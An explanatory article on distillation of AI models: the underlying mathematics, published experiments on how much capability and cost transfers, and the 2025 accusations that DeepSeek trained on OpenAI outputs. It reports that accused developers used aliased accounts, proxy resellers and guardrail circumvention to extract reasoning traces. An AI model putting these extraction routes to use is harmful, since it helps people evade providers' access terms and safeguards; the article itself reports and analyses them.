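# Distillation of frontier AI models by developers in permissive jurisdictions

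## What is distillation, and what can an outsider learn from a model's outputs?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually stronger and more expensive, and the aim is to give the student much of its ability for less than the teacher cost to build. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. The practice became a political issue when American companies began to accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this.

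How much an outsider can learn this way depends on what they can see of the teacher model and on how much of the student model's training outputs from other developers' models can replace.

### How developers build and sell a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

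It acquires this ability in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token across trillions of words. Most of the expense is computation, which developers count in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything that then makes the base model useful. (Some developers distinguish a "mid-training" stage for specialist material such as code, though the boundary is blurry.) Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Many recent models also write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer. Most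 providers now hide or summarise these traces, partly to keep competitors from training on them.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. People a provider refuses to sell to can buy access through a proxy reseller, also called a "transfer station", which hides who is using the model.

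### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The technical meaning of "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The three Google researchers wanted to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small, fast one. They observed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers contain information. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the word "BMW", so they trained the small network to match the large one's whole probability distribution.

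A confident teacher's small probabilities are so close to zero that they would barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distribution with a parameter T, the temperature. If vᵢ is the teacher's raw score (its "logit") for option i, then the teacher's softened probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

and the student's probability qᵢ(T) follows from its own logits in the same way. At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T spreads them out. The student then learns by minimising

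L = (1 − w) · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)] + w · [−log q_c(1)]

The left-hand bracket is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The right-hand bracket rewards the student for putting probability on the correct answer c, when it is known. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight w on that term. The factor T² compensates for the training signal from the softened targets, which shrinks as 1/T². After training, the student runs at T = 1.

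To see the effect, suppose the vocabulary has only three words. For the next word in "She parked the ...", the teacher assigns logits of 6 to "car", 3 to "truck" and 0 to "carrot". The student starts with logits of 3, 0 and 0, so it already favours "car" but gives "truck" and "carrot" the same probability.

| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 | Push on student's logit from teacher's distribution | Push from the single word "car" |
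|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.576 | +0.27 | +0.09 |
| truck | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0.212 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| carrot | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.212 | −0.37 | −0.05 |

The last two columns give the direction and strength of one training step, first with w = 0 and then with ordinary training on the answer "car". Training on the teacher's distribution raises "truck" and lowers "carrot", while training on the answer alone lowers both by the same amount.

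Hinton and colleagues showed how much information such distributions contain. They distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, leaving every example of the digit 3 out of the student's training material. The student initially answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted a single parameter to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

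With language models, the same loss applies at every position in a text, summed over the whole vocabulary. Computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for more than a hundred thousand tokens at each position, which are easy to get for someone who has the teacher's weights.

### What API customers do instead

An API customer typically sends a large number of prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. If x is a prompt and y = y₁, y₂, ... is the answer that the teacher happened to produce, the student minimises

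L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁)

which is the same as maximising the log-likelihood that the student gives to the teacher's answer. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation, and mathematically it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a machine as the author of the examples. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text alone, calls such access "the practical reality" for models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

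A customer who sees only text loses some information, but perhaps less than it seems. One sampled answer amounts to the last column of the table. A thousand samples of the same sentence would contain about 950 cars, 47 trucks and two carrots, and training on all of them would push the student towards the teacher's actual distribution. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, states formally that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective as training on the full distribution. The full distribution gives more information per example, with less noise, so a text-only customer needs more examples to get the same result.

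Some providers return a few of a model's token probabilities, as "log probabilities". Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, and found that 23% returned any, between 5 and 20 per token. According to a survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), the documented maximum is 20 at OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface ignores requests for log probabilities, according to its documentation in *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, write that many providers restricted the feature because researchers had shown that log probabilities could be used to extract internal details of a closed model, including the contents of one of its layers.

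The 20 most likely tokens, out of some 150,000, hold most of the probability. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small Qwen model, the tokens outside the top 20 held about 18% of it on average. The paper also compared different kinds of access by teaching a small model to solve school mathematics problems, then trying to transfer the new skill to a copy of the model from before that training. Training the copy on the top token scores for the problems recovered 12% of the teacher's gain, compared with 56% for the full scores and 96% for solutions the teacher had written. The comparison is somewhat biased toward text, since the scores covered the problems and not the worked solutions, and it involved one tiny model and a student with the same origin. It still suggests that hiding the probabilities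 doesn't prevent distillation from text, which is the main route. A step-by-step solution shows the student how to get to the answer, which is also why reasoning traces are so valuable to a distiller.

### Teachers as data-makers and graders

A developer can buy more than answers from a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, describes models that write new prompts from a few seed examples, rewrite existing ones, and filter out bad answers. Material made this way is called synthetic data. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign", in the sense that developers use large numbers of tokens to clean and refine data they already have.

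A developer can also show the teacher two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Thousands of these comparisons make a dataset for training the student's preferences. The method is attractive because a model's comparisons are much cheaper than a person's. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at 1 to 10 dollars or more, and that of a model's at less than a cent.

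In rubric-based grading, the developer lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, the student writes an answer, and the teacher scores it against the list. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student does not have to imitate the teacher's writing. Anthropic reports requests of this type in the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, one of the three Chinese laboratories.

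Lambert doubts that this matters much in practice. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders throughout a large reinforcement-learning run, and that their grades are messy anyway. He thinks distillation is mainly useful earlier, in fine-tuning and mid-training, where example answers give the student its initial reasoning habits. More fundamentally, the student has to generate its own attempts in reinforcement learning, so a developer must pay for this step even if it can buy the teacher's answers. Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes up most of the computation.

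### On-policy distillation

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's answers trains only on texts in which the teacher wrote every earlier step. When it generates text on its own, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made. The text then looks unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Specialists call this exposure bias. A classical result about imitation learning shows that if a student errs with probability ε at each step, its total expected loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL², whereas correction on its own attempts can keep the growth to εL. Lambert warns that the result carries over to language models only as an analogy, but such correction is still worthwhile when answers are thousands of tokens long.

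On-policy distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, supplies that correction. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training.) The student writes an answer, and the teacher, instead of writing its own, computes how probable it would have found each token the student chose. In the version now common, the student receives for each token yₜ the reward

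rₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the three-word example, a student that writes "carrot" receives a reward of about −3, and one that writes "car" or "truck" receives +0.04. Thinking Machines compares the arrangement to chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won; fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice never reaches. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of one's own moves.

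On-policy distillation is difficult for an API customer because the teacher must score text it did not write, and commercial providers sell log probabilities only for the tokens of the teacher's own response. The student and teacher usually also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their scores line up. Models in one laboratory's family easily meet both conditions, and a student and an open-weight teacher of the same lineage often do too. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method succeeds only when the two models have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher offers the student something new.

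Some methods need only the teacher's text, from which they derive a substitute for its token-by-token scores. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student for answers that the second model classifies as the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines feedback in the form of rubrics drawn from the teacher's text.

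Chinese developers have taken up the method eagerly, mostly using their own models as teachers. The phone and electronics company Xiaomi described a multi-teacher version in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The developer fine-tunes one base model on a broad collection of examples. It then copies this model several times and uses reinforcement learning to train each copy in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Next, the fine-tuned model writes answers in every field, and the specialist for each field scores them token by token. The result is a single model with nearly all of the specialists' skill. *ACLArena* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models that rely on this procedure, with full-vocabulary probabilities of the kind Hinton and colleagues used, and also names Qwen3 and GLM-5 as users of on-policy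 distillation. So when a Chinese technical report mentions distillation, it may well be describing a company's work on its own models, and the mention alone is not evidence that anyone copied Claude or GPT.

### What distillation is not, and when it is unauthorised

A distiller trains another model, the student, to behave similarly to the original on the prompts the distiller thought to try. The student must be capable to begin with. Someone who steals the original's weights, the file containing its parameters, has the model itself and everything it can do.

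Distillation also differs from copying a published method. A laboratory that reads how a competitor trained a model and repeats the process uses the competitor's ideas but doesn't need its model's outputs. The two are often combined, however. Thinking Machines copied a method when it reproduced a result from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and it also practiced distillation because it used open-weight Qwen models as teacher and student.

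A laboratory that shrinks its own large model into a cheaper one is distilling in the full sense. Anthropic says that leading laboratories do this routinely, and nobody objects, because the teacher model's owner has agreed. Training on an open-weight model is likewise authorised if its licence allows it. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaches the provider's terms or access rules; US officials call this "adversarial distillation". API providers' terms have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic also offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The technique can be identical whether or not it is authorised. Unauthorised distillation is not only a Chinese practice. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about these terms in 2022 and 2023, and that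 no provider has acted against the smaller ones among them.

### Permissive jurisdictions, and how far China is one

A permissive jurisdiction, or haven, is a country or territory whose law does not forbid an activity restricted elsewhere, or whose authorities do not enforce the rules against it. It resembles a tax haven or a flag of convenience, where a small place attracts business by imposing few requirements. In a haven for distillation, a developer could train on a foreign provider's outputs, in breach of the provider's terms, with little to fear from local courts or regulators. A state can be a haven for distillation even if it regulates AI strictly in other respects.

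China is the main case, though it only partly fits the idea of a permissive jurisdiction. American providers have trouble enforcing their terms there, but China is also a very large country with its own AI rules and several developers at or near the frontier. These developers pretrain their own base models, run reinforcement learning at scale and publish methods that American companies then adopt. Unlike a small territory that hosted distillers and had little besides the foreign teacher model, China would still have most of its AI industry if every American API closed to its developers.

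## How much capability do published experiments transfer, and at what cost?

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, a group at Stanford University released Alpaca. The group had made it by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The group reported that this cost less than $600 and that Alpaca conversed much like GPT-3.5. Other groups soon did the same with answers from ChatGPT.

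Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much student models learned from ChatGPT's outputs. The students picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and became better at following instructions, and crowd workers who compared their answers with ChatGPT's often missed the difference. But the students fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, but that if two companies have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's assistant without paying people to write examples.

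### What reasoning traces changed

Most answers in these early datasets were short, whereas a reasoning trace includes the checks and the abandoned attempts as well as the solution.

Training on traces instead of final answers makes a large difference to a weak student. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on questions and final answers solved 3.4% of GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. When trained on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 52 to 55%. Summaries of the traces helped less. On the harder MATH benchmark, the model solved only 12 to 16% after training on traces, compared with 11% after training on final answers. Before this training, it solved under 1% of GSM8K, a score so low that it was probably failing to give answers in the expected form. Some of the gain probably comes from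 fixing that.

A student model that already reasons well gains less from training on another model's output. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and 67.8% after training on the output of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the training data included only the answers, without the reasoning, the student's score fell to 31.4%, apparently because it had learned to answer without reasoning first.

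### DeepSeek's distillation of R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A partly trained version of R1 attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable solutions, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other ordinary uses. The full set of 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek fine-tuned each smaller model on this set for two or three passes and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

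The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first try. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
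| R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
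| GPT-4o, for comparison | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student comes within about ten points of its teacher on every test, but transfer can be uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scores only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Competition mathematics depends on a way of working that a small model can learn from examples. Science questions also require a lot of knowledge, which a model this small has little room to store and which traces about other problems mostly don't supply.

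The students in the table differ in starting model as well as size. The 1.5B and 7B students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and their AIME scores would probably have been lower with general-purpose starting models. The 70B Llama student does slightly worse on AIME than the 32B Qwen student despite having more than twice the parameters. The 32B student does nearly as much computation per token as its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

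*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, says that the smaller models distilled from R1 learned from its full token probabilities. DeepSeek's paper instead describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which an outsider who could see R1's traces could also have done.

DeepSeek also tested whether the teacher was necessary. It trained the same 32B Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for over 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step, or more than five million attempts in total.

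| 32B model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's output | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

For a model of this size, copying a good teacher worked far better than reinforcement learning, but the comparison leaves out what DeepSeek spent training the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

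### How much data the student needs

A student may need fewer than 800,000 examples to learn a narrow skill. *s1* (2025) used 1,000. Its teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, accessed through the API, and its student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. The student scored 56.7% on AIME and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on about 800 times as many examples, scored 16 points higher on AIME but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond, though it had a different teacher and a slightly different starting model.

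The 1,000 worked solutions probably taught a model that already knew the mathematics to reason at length before answering, since so few examples can't contain much mathematics. The headline score also reflects s1's test-time technique, in which the experimenters stop the model from finishing and append the word "Wait" so that it continues reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning traces did not prevent an earlier attempt at distillation. In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Huang, Zou and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model on tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 series. OpenAI returned only summaries, so they prompted o1-mini to expand these into full solutions. Their student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview, and they presented this as surpassing o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning*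 (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that this doesn't mean the student overtook its teacher. The teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could also easily be due to chance, and without a score for the student before training, nobody can tell how much of its performance came from o1.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger open projects that followed, used the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B as teacher to build OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The project's 7B student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's 7B student. QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family, so the result doesn't show that the recipe works as well between unrelated models. The project also covered only mathematics, code and science.

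Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, drew on the OpenThoughts recipe. According to Epoch AI, the model outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was one part of a long pipeline, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

### Coding agents

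Mathematics problems have short answers, and a model solves each one in a single response. Much of the commercial value of the leading models now lies in agents, which work on a task over many steps by reading files, running commands, checking the results and trying again. A training example for an agent is the record of a whole session. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

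Distillation also transfers programming ability cheaply. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model change an existing program, write up the change as a request, and then try to reproduce it from the request alone. They trained student models on records of these sessions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 24.4% to 46.6% when its teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight Chinese model that scores 50.5%. A better teacher, GLM-4.6, which scores 60.8%, brought the same student to only 49.5%. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 31.7% with either teacher. The stronger teacher's advantage appeared only with large amounts of data.

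Shen and colleagues also found that they did not need to check the teacher's work, because sessions where the teacher failed to reproduce the change were as useful as sessions where it succeeded, at least up to 7,400 examples. They think that even a failed session shows how to read a request, navigate a program and turn an intention into code. This saves a distiller from building test environments for every task.

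The choice of tasks matters a lot, however. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 controlled experiments, each changing one stage of the data preparation. Across 95 sources of tasks, an 8B student's score on a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0 to about 32%. The skills the student gained also depended on the training material. Synthetic bug reports helped most with SWE-bench, while questions from a forum for computer users helped more with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Adding more sessions on the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 32,000 and 100,000 examples, but improvement resumed after the team rewrote some of the tasks to make them more varied.

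Fine-tuning on the final dataset of 100,000 sessions raised a 32B Qwen3 model's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The gains were very uneven. The model went from 9% to 44% on financial tasks but gained less than four points on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages. All the fine-tuned models came from the Qwen3 family, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the data from that of Alibaba's pretraining.

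Lambert says that prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning dataset to get, and that such datasets have contained on the order of a million prompts. That fits these results, since a distiller can buy answers through an API but still has to come up with many varied prompts.

Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, helped 8B models more after distillation than without it. Averaged over three coding and terminal benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% before further training and 3.6% after reinforcement learning alone, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. A distilled version scored 15.1%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 21.7%, a gain beyond what fine-tuning on the teacher's text had provided.

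Fine-tuning on a teacher's output can make an already capable student worse. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba had already trained as a coding assistant and which solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it on sessions from a 27B Qwen teacher lowered that score to 54.8% and also lowered its scores on two related benchmarks. On-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the tasks itself and the teacher scores each token, raised the SWE-bench Verified score to as much as 61.7%. The fine-tuning data included the teacher's failures, and He and colleagues expect that removing them would recover part of the loss. Shen and colleagues had found such failures harmless, but their student started at 24.4% and so had less existing skill to lose.

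He and colleagues got on-policy distillation to work between models with different tokenizers by averaging the scores of tokens that don't line up. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air gained about four points on a harder version of SWE-bench. But developers who buy answers from Claude or GPT can't get these scores through the API. They can train only on text, which helped least in the experiments where the student was already strong.

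### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Raoof and colleagues also gave the same tasks to five teachers and trained an 8B student on 10,000 sessions from each. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which averaged 11.9% over three benchmarks. The students of the four Chinese open-weight teachers, three versions of GLM and one of Kimi, averaged between 16.5% and 18.6%. The best three students were nearly tied, so the experiment is stronger evidence against Codex as a teacher than for any particular GLM model.

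One likely reason is that OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, while an open-weight model returns everything it writes. Shen and colleagues chose an open-weight teacher partly because they found complete traces essential to data quality. Session length may also matter. Raoof and colleagues trained better students by discarding sessions with fewer than five turns, even when they held the total number of tokens constant. A very capable model that solves a task in three turns may therefore give a student little to imitate.

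The problem also arises with open models. Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams both struggled greatly to update their recipes to use the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". The result also depends on how the training data is prepared. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) kept the teacher fixed and changed only how the sessions were put together, which raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by as much as 10.8 points. A laboratory with access to a better model can easily end up with a worse student than one that prepares its data well.

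### Limits of breadth and size

Experiments so far have mostly measured tasks with checkable answers, where a student can come close to its teacher. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose 72B Qwen assistant on 10,750 mathematical examples derived from o1, half of them in Chinese, and tested it on other subjects. Experts rated its answers to 100 open-ended questions higher than before, and it became slightly less inclined to accept false premises in a question. Its factual knowledge did not improve. Its score went from 10.6% to 10.4% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and from 69.1% to 62.7% on a Chinese set of factual questions. Some of the new errors arose because the student wrote as if it were using a search engine, which it didn't have, and made up the results.

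This agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. Reasoning traces transfer more problem-solving ability than short chatbot answers did, but facts still come mainly from pretraining. Epoch AI notes the same weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which do worse than their full-sized counterparts on tasks that require a lot of knowledge recall. It also estimates that R1's students reached their MATH scores with several orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than other models would have needed, but their GPQA scores with only several times less. Mathematics benchmarks therefore overstate how much capability distillation transfers overall. The essay's author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

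A teacher's ability also largely limits its student's. Shen and colleagues found a small exception when they specialised a 32B student in a single program, the web framework Django. After 8,000 sessions costing about $1,300, the student solved 52.2% of the Django problems, against 51.2% for the teacher. The difference is within the margin of error, but the student is less than a third of the teacher's size. They attribute the result to the student having knowledge of Django in its weights, while the teacher had to look things up as it worked. They expect students to exceed their teachers only slightly on broader tasks, so a developer at the frontier, with no stronger model to learn from, may have to rely on reinforcement learning.

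### The cost of a distilled model

A standard approximation puts the computation needed to train a model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. For one pass of a 32B model over 4 billion tokens, this gives 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹, or 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek's dataset was slightly larger, at 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through it two or three times, so the actual figure is between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹.

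Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining the 32B model, or 1,400 to 2,100 times the compute used for the distillation.

DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. If the chip delivers about 40% of its theoretical speed, which is typical of a well-run training job, the costs are roughly as follows.

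| Training of a 32B model | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Distillation, 2 to 3 passes over 4.3 billion tokens | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,150–1,700 | $2,300–3,400 |
| Larger fine-tuning, 3 passes over 40 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $32,000 |

The last row uses the scale of a real fine-tuning stage, which *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a family of coding models. An open-weight teacher model generated part of the fine-tuning data. Even at this scale, fine-tuning would take under 1% of the computation that pretraining takes.

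Generating the training data can cost more than the training itself. DeepSeek needed only 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000, to create its fine-tuning data because it ran its own models. An API customer would pay about $65,000 for 4.3 billion output tokens at $15 per million, Anthropic's 2025 list price for its mid-range Claude Sonnet models, and about $108,000 at $25 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. At $50 per million, the same number of tokens would cost $215,000.

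The actual cost would be higher, because a customer who follows DeepSeek's procedure pays for several attempts at each problem and discards the wrong ones. Providers also usually charge the full rate for hidden reasoning. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier project paid about 52 cents for each coding session with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, a dataset as large as that of Raoof and colleagues would have cost about $52,000. Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 on data and training together, using an open-weight teacher on rented chips.

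All these sums are small for a company, and some are within reach of a university group. They exclude salaries, failed experiments, the work of finding good prompts, and the cost of pretraining a capable base model, which somebody else supplied. Epoch AI puts the computation behind R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 32B student took almost as much, about 3.5 × 10²⁴, nearly all of it in pretraining. Distillation can save pretraining indirectly, when a smaller student reaches a score that would otherwise take a larger model, and Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain in efficiency is based on this. But every student in these experiments started from a pretrained model. DeepSeek could make its six students for a few thousand dollars each because Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the pretraining and released the weights.

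## What was DeepSeek accused of in 2025, and what is known?

R1, which DeepSeek used as the teacher in its own distillation experiments, was the subject of the first widely publicised dispute over unauthorised distillation. OpenAI, Microsoft and American officials suspected that DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1. R1 matched the full version of o1 on AIME 2024, where o1 scored 79.2%. Few developers had produced a reasoning model by then, and DeepSeek seemed to have done so for very little money.

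### The accusations

The earliest reported evidence dates from autumn 2024, before R1's release, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data out of OpenAI's API. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI and Microsoft blocked the accounts on suspicion of distillation. Any paying customer can get data out of the API by asking for answers, so Bloomberg's word "exfiltrating" does not necessarily imply a break-in. The timing would fit equally well with R1 or with V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024.

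OpenAI said less in public. Its statement accused Chinese companies "and others" of constantly trying to distil leading American models, but did not name DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune (2025) asked for evidence against DeepSeek. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft, OpenAI investigate China’s DeepSeek over data breach*. He did not say what the evidence was.

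In April 2025, the Select Committee on China of the US House of Representatives found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to imitate American models. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that American AI companies told the committee they had "high confidence" of this. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the companies alleged that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. Dozens would have been enough to collect as much text as DeepSeek's whole 800,000-example fine-tuning set, since fifty accounts each drawing about a million tokens a day could do so in three months.

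The committee also quoted an unnamed OpenAI executive, who wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees circumventing guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs", which "can be used" for distillation. The executive did not say in this passage that DeepSeek trained R1 on those outputs. A longer quotation in the Israeli business paper CTech shows that the testimony also included observations of R1 itself, but a resemblance between two models' outputs is weaker evidence than a record of where the training data came from.

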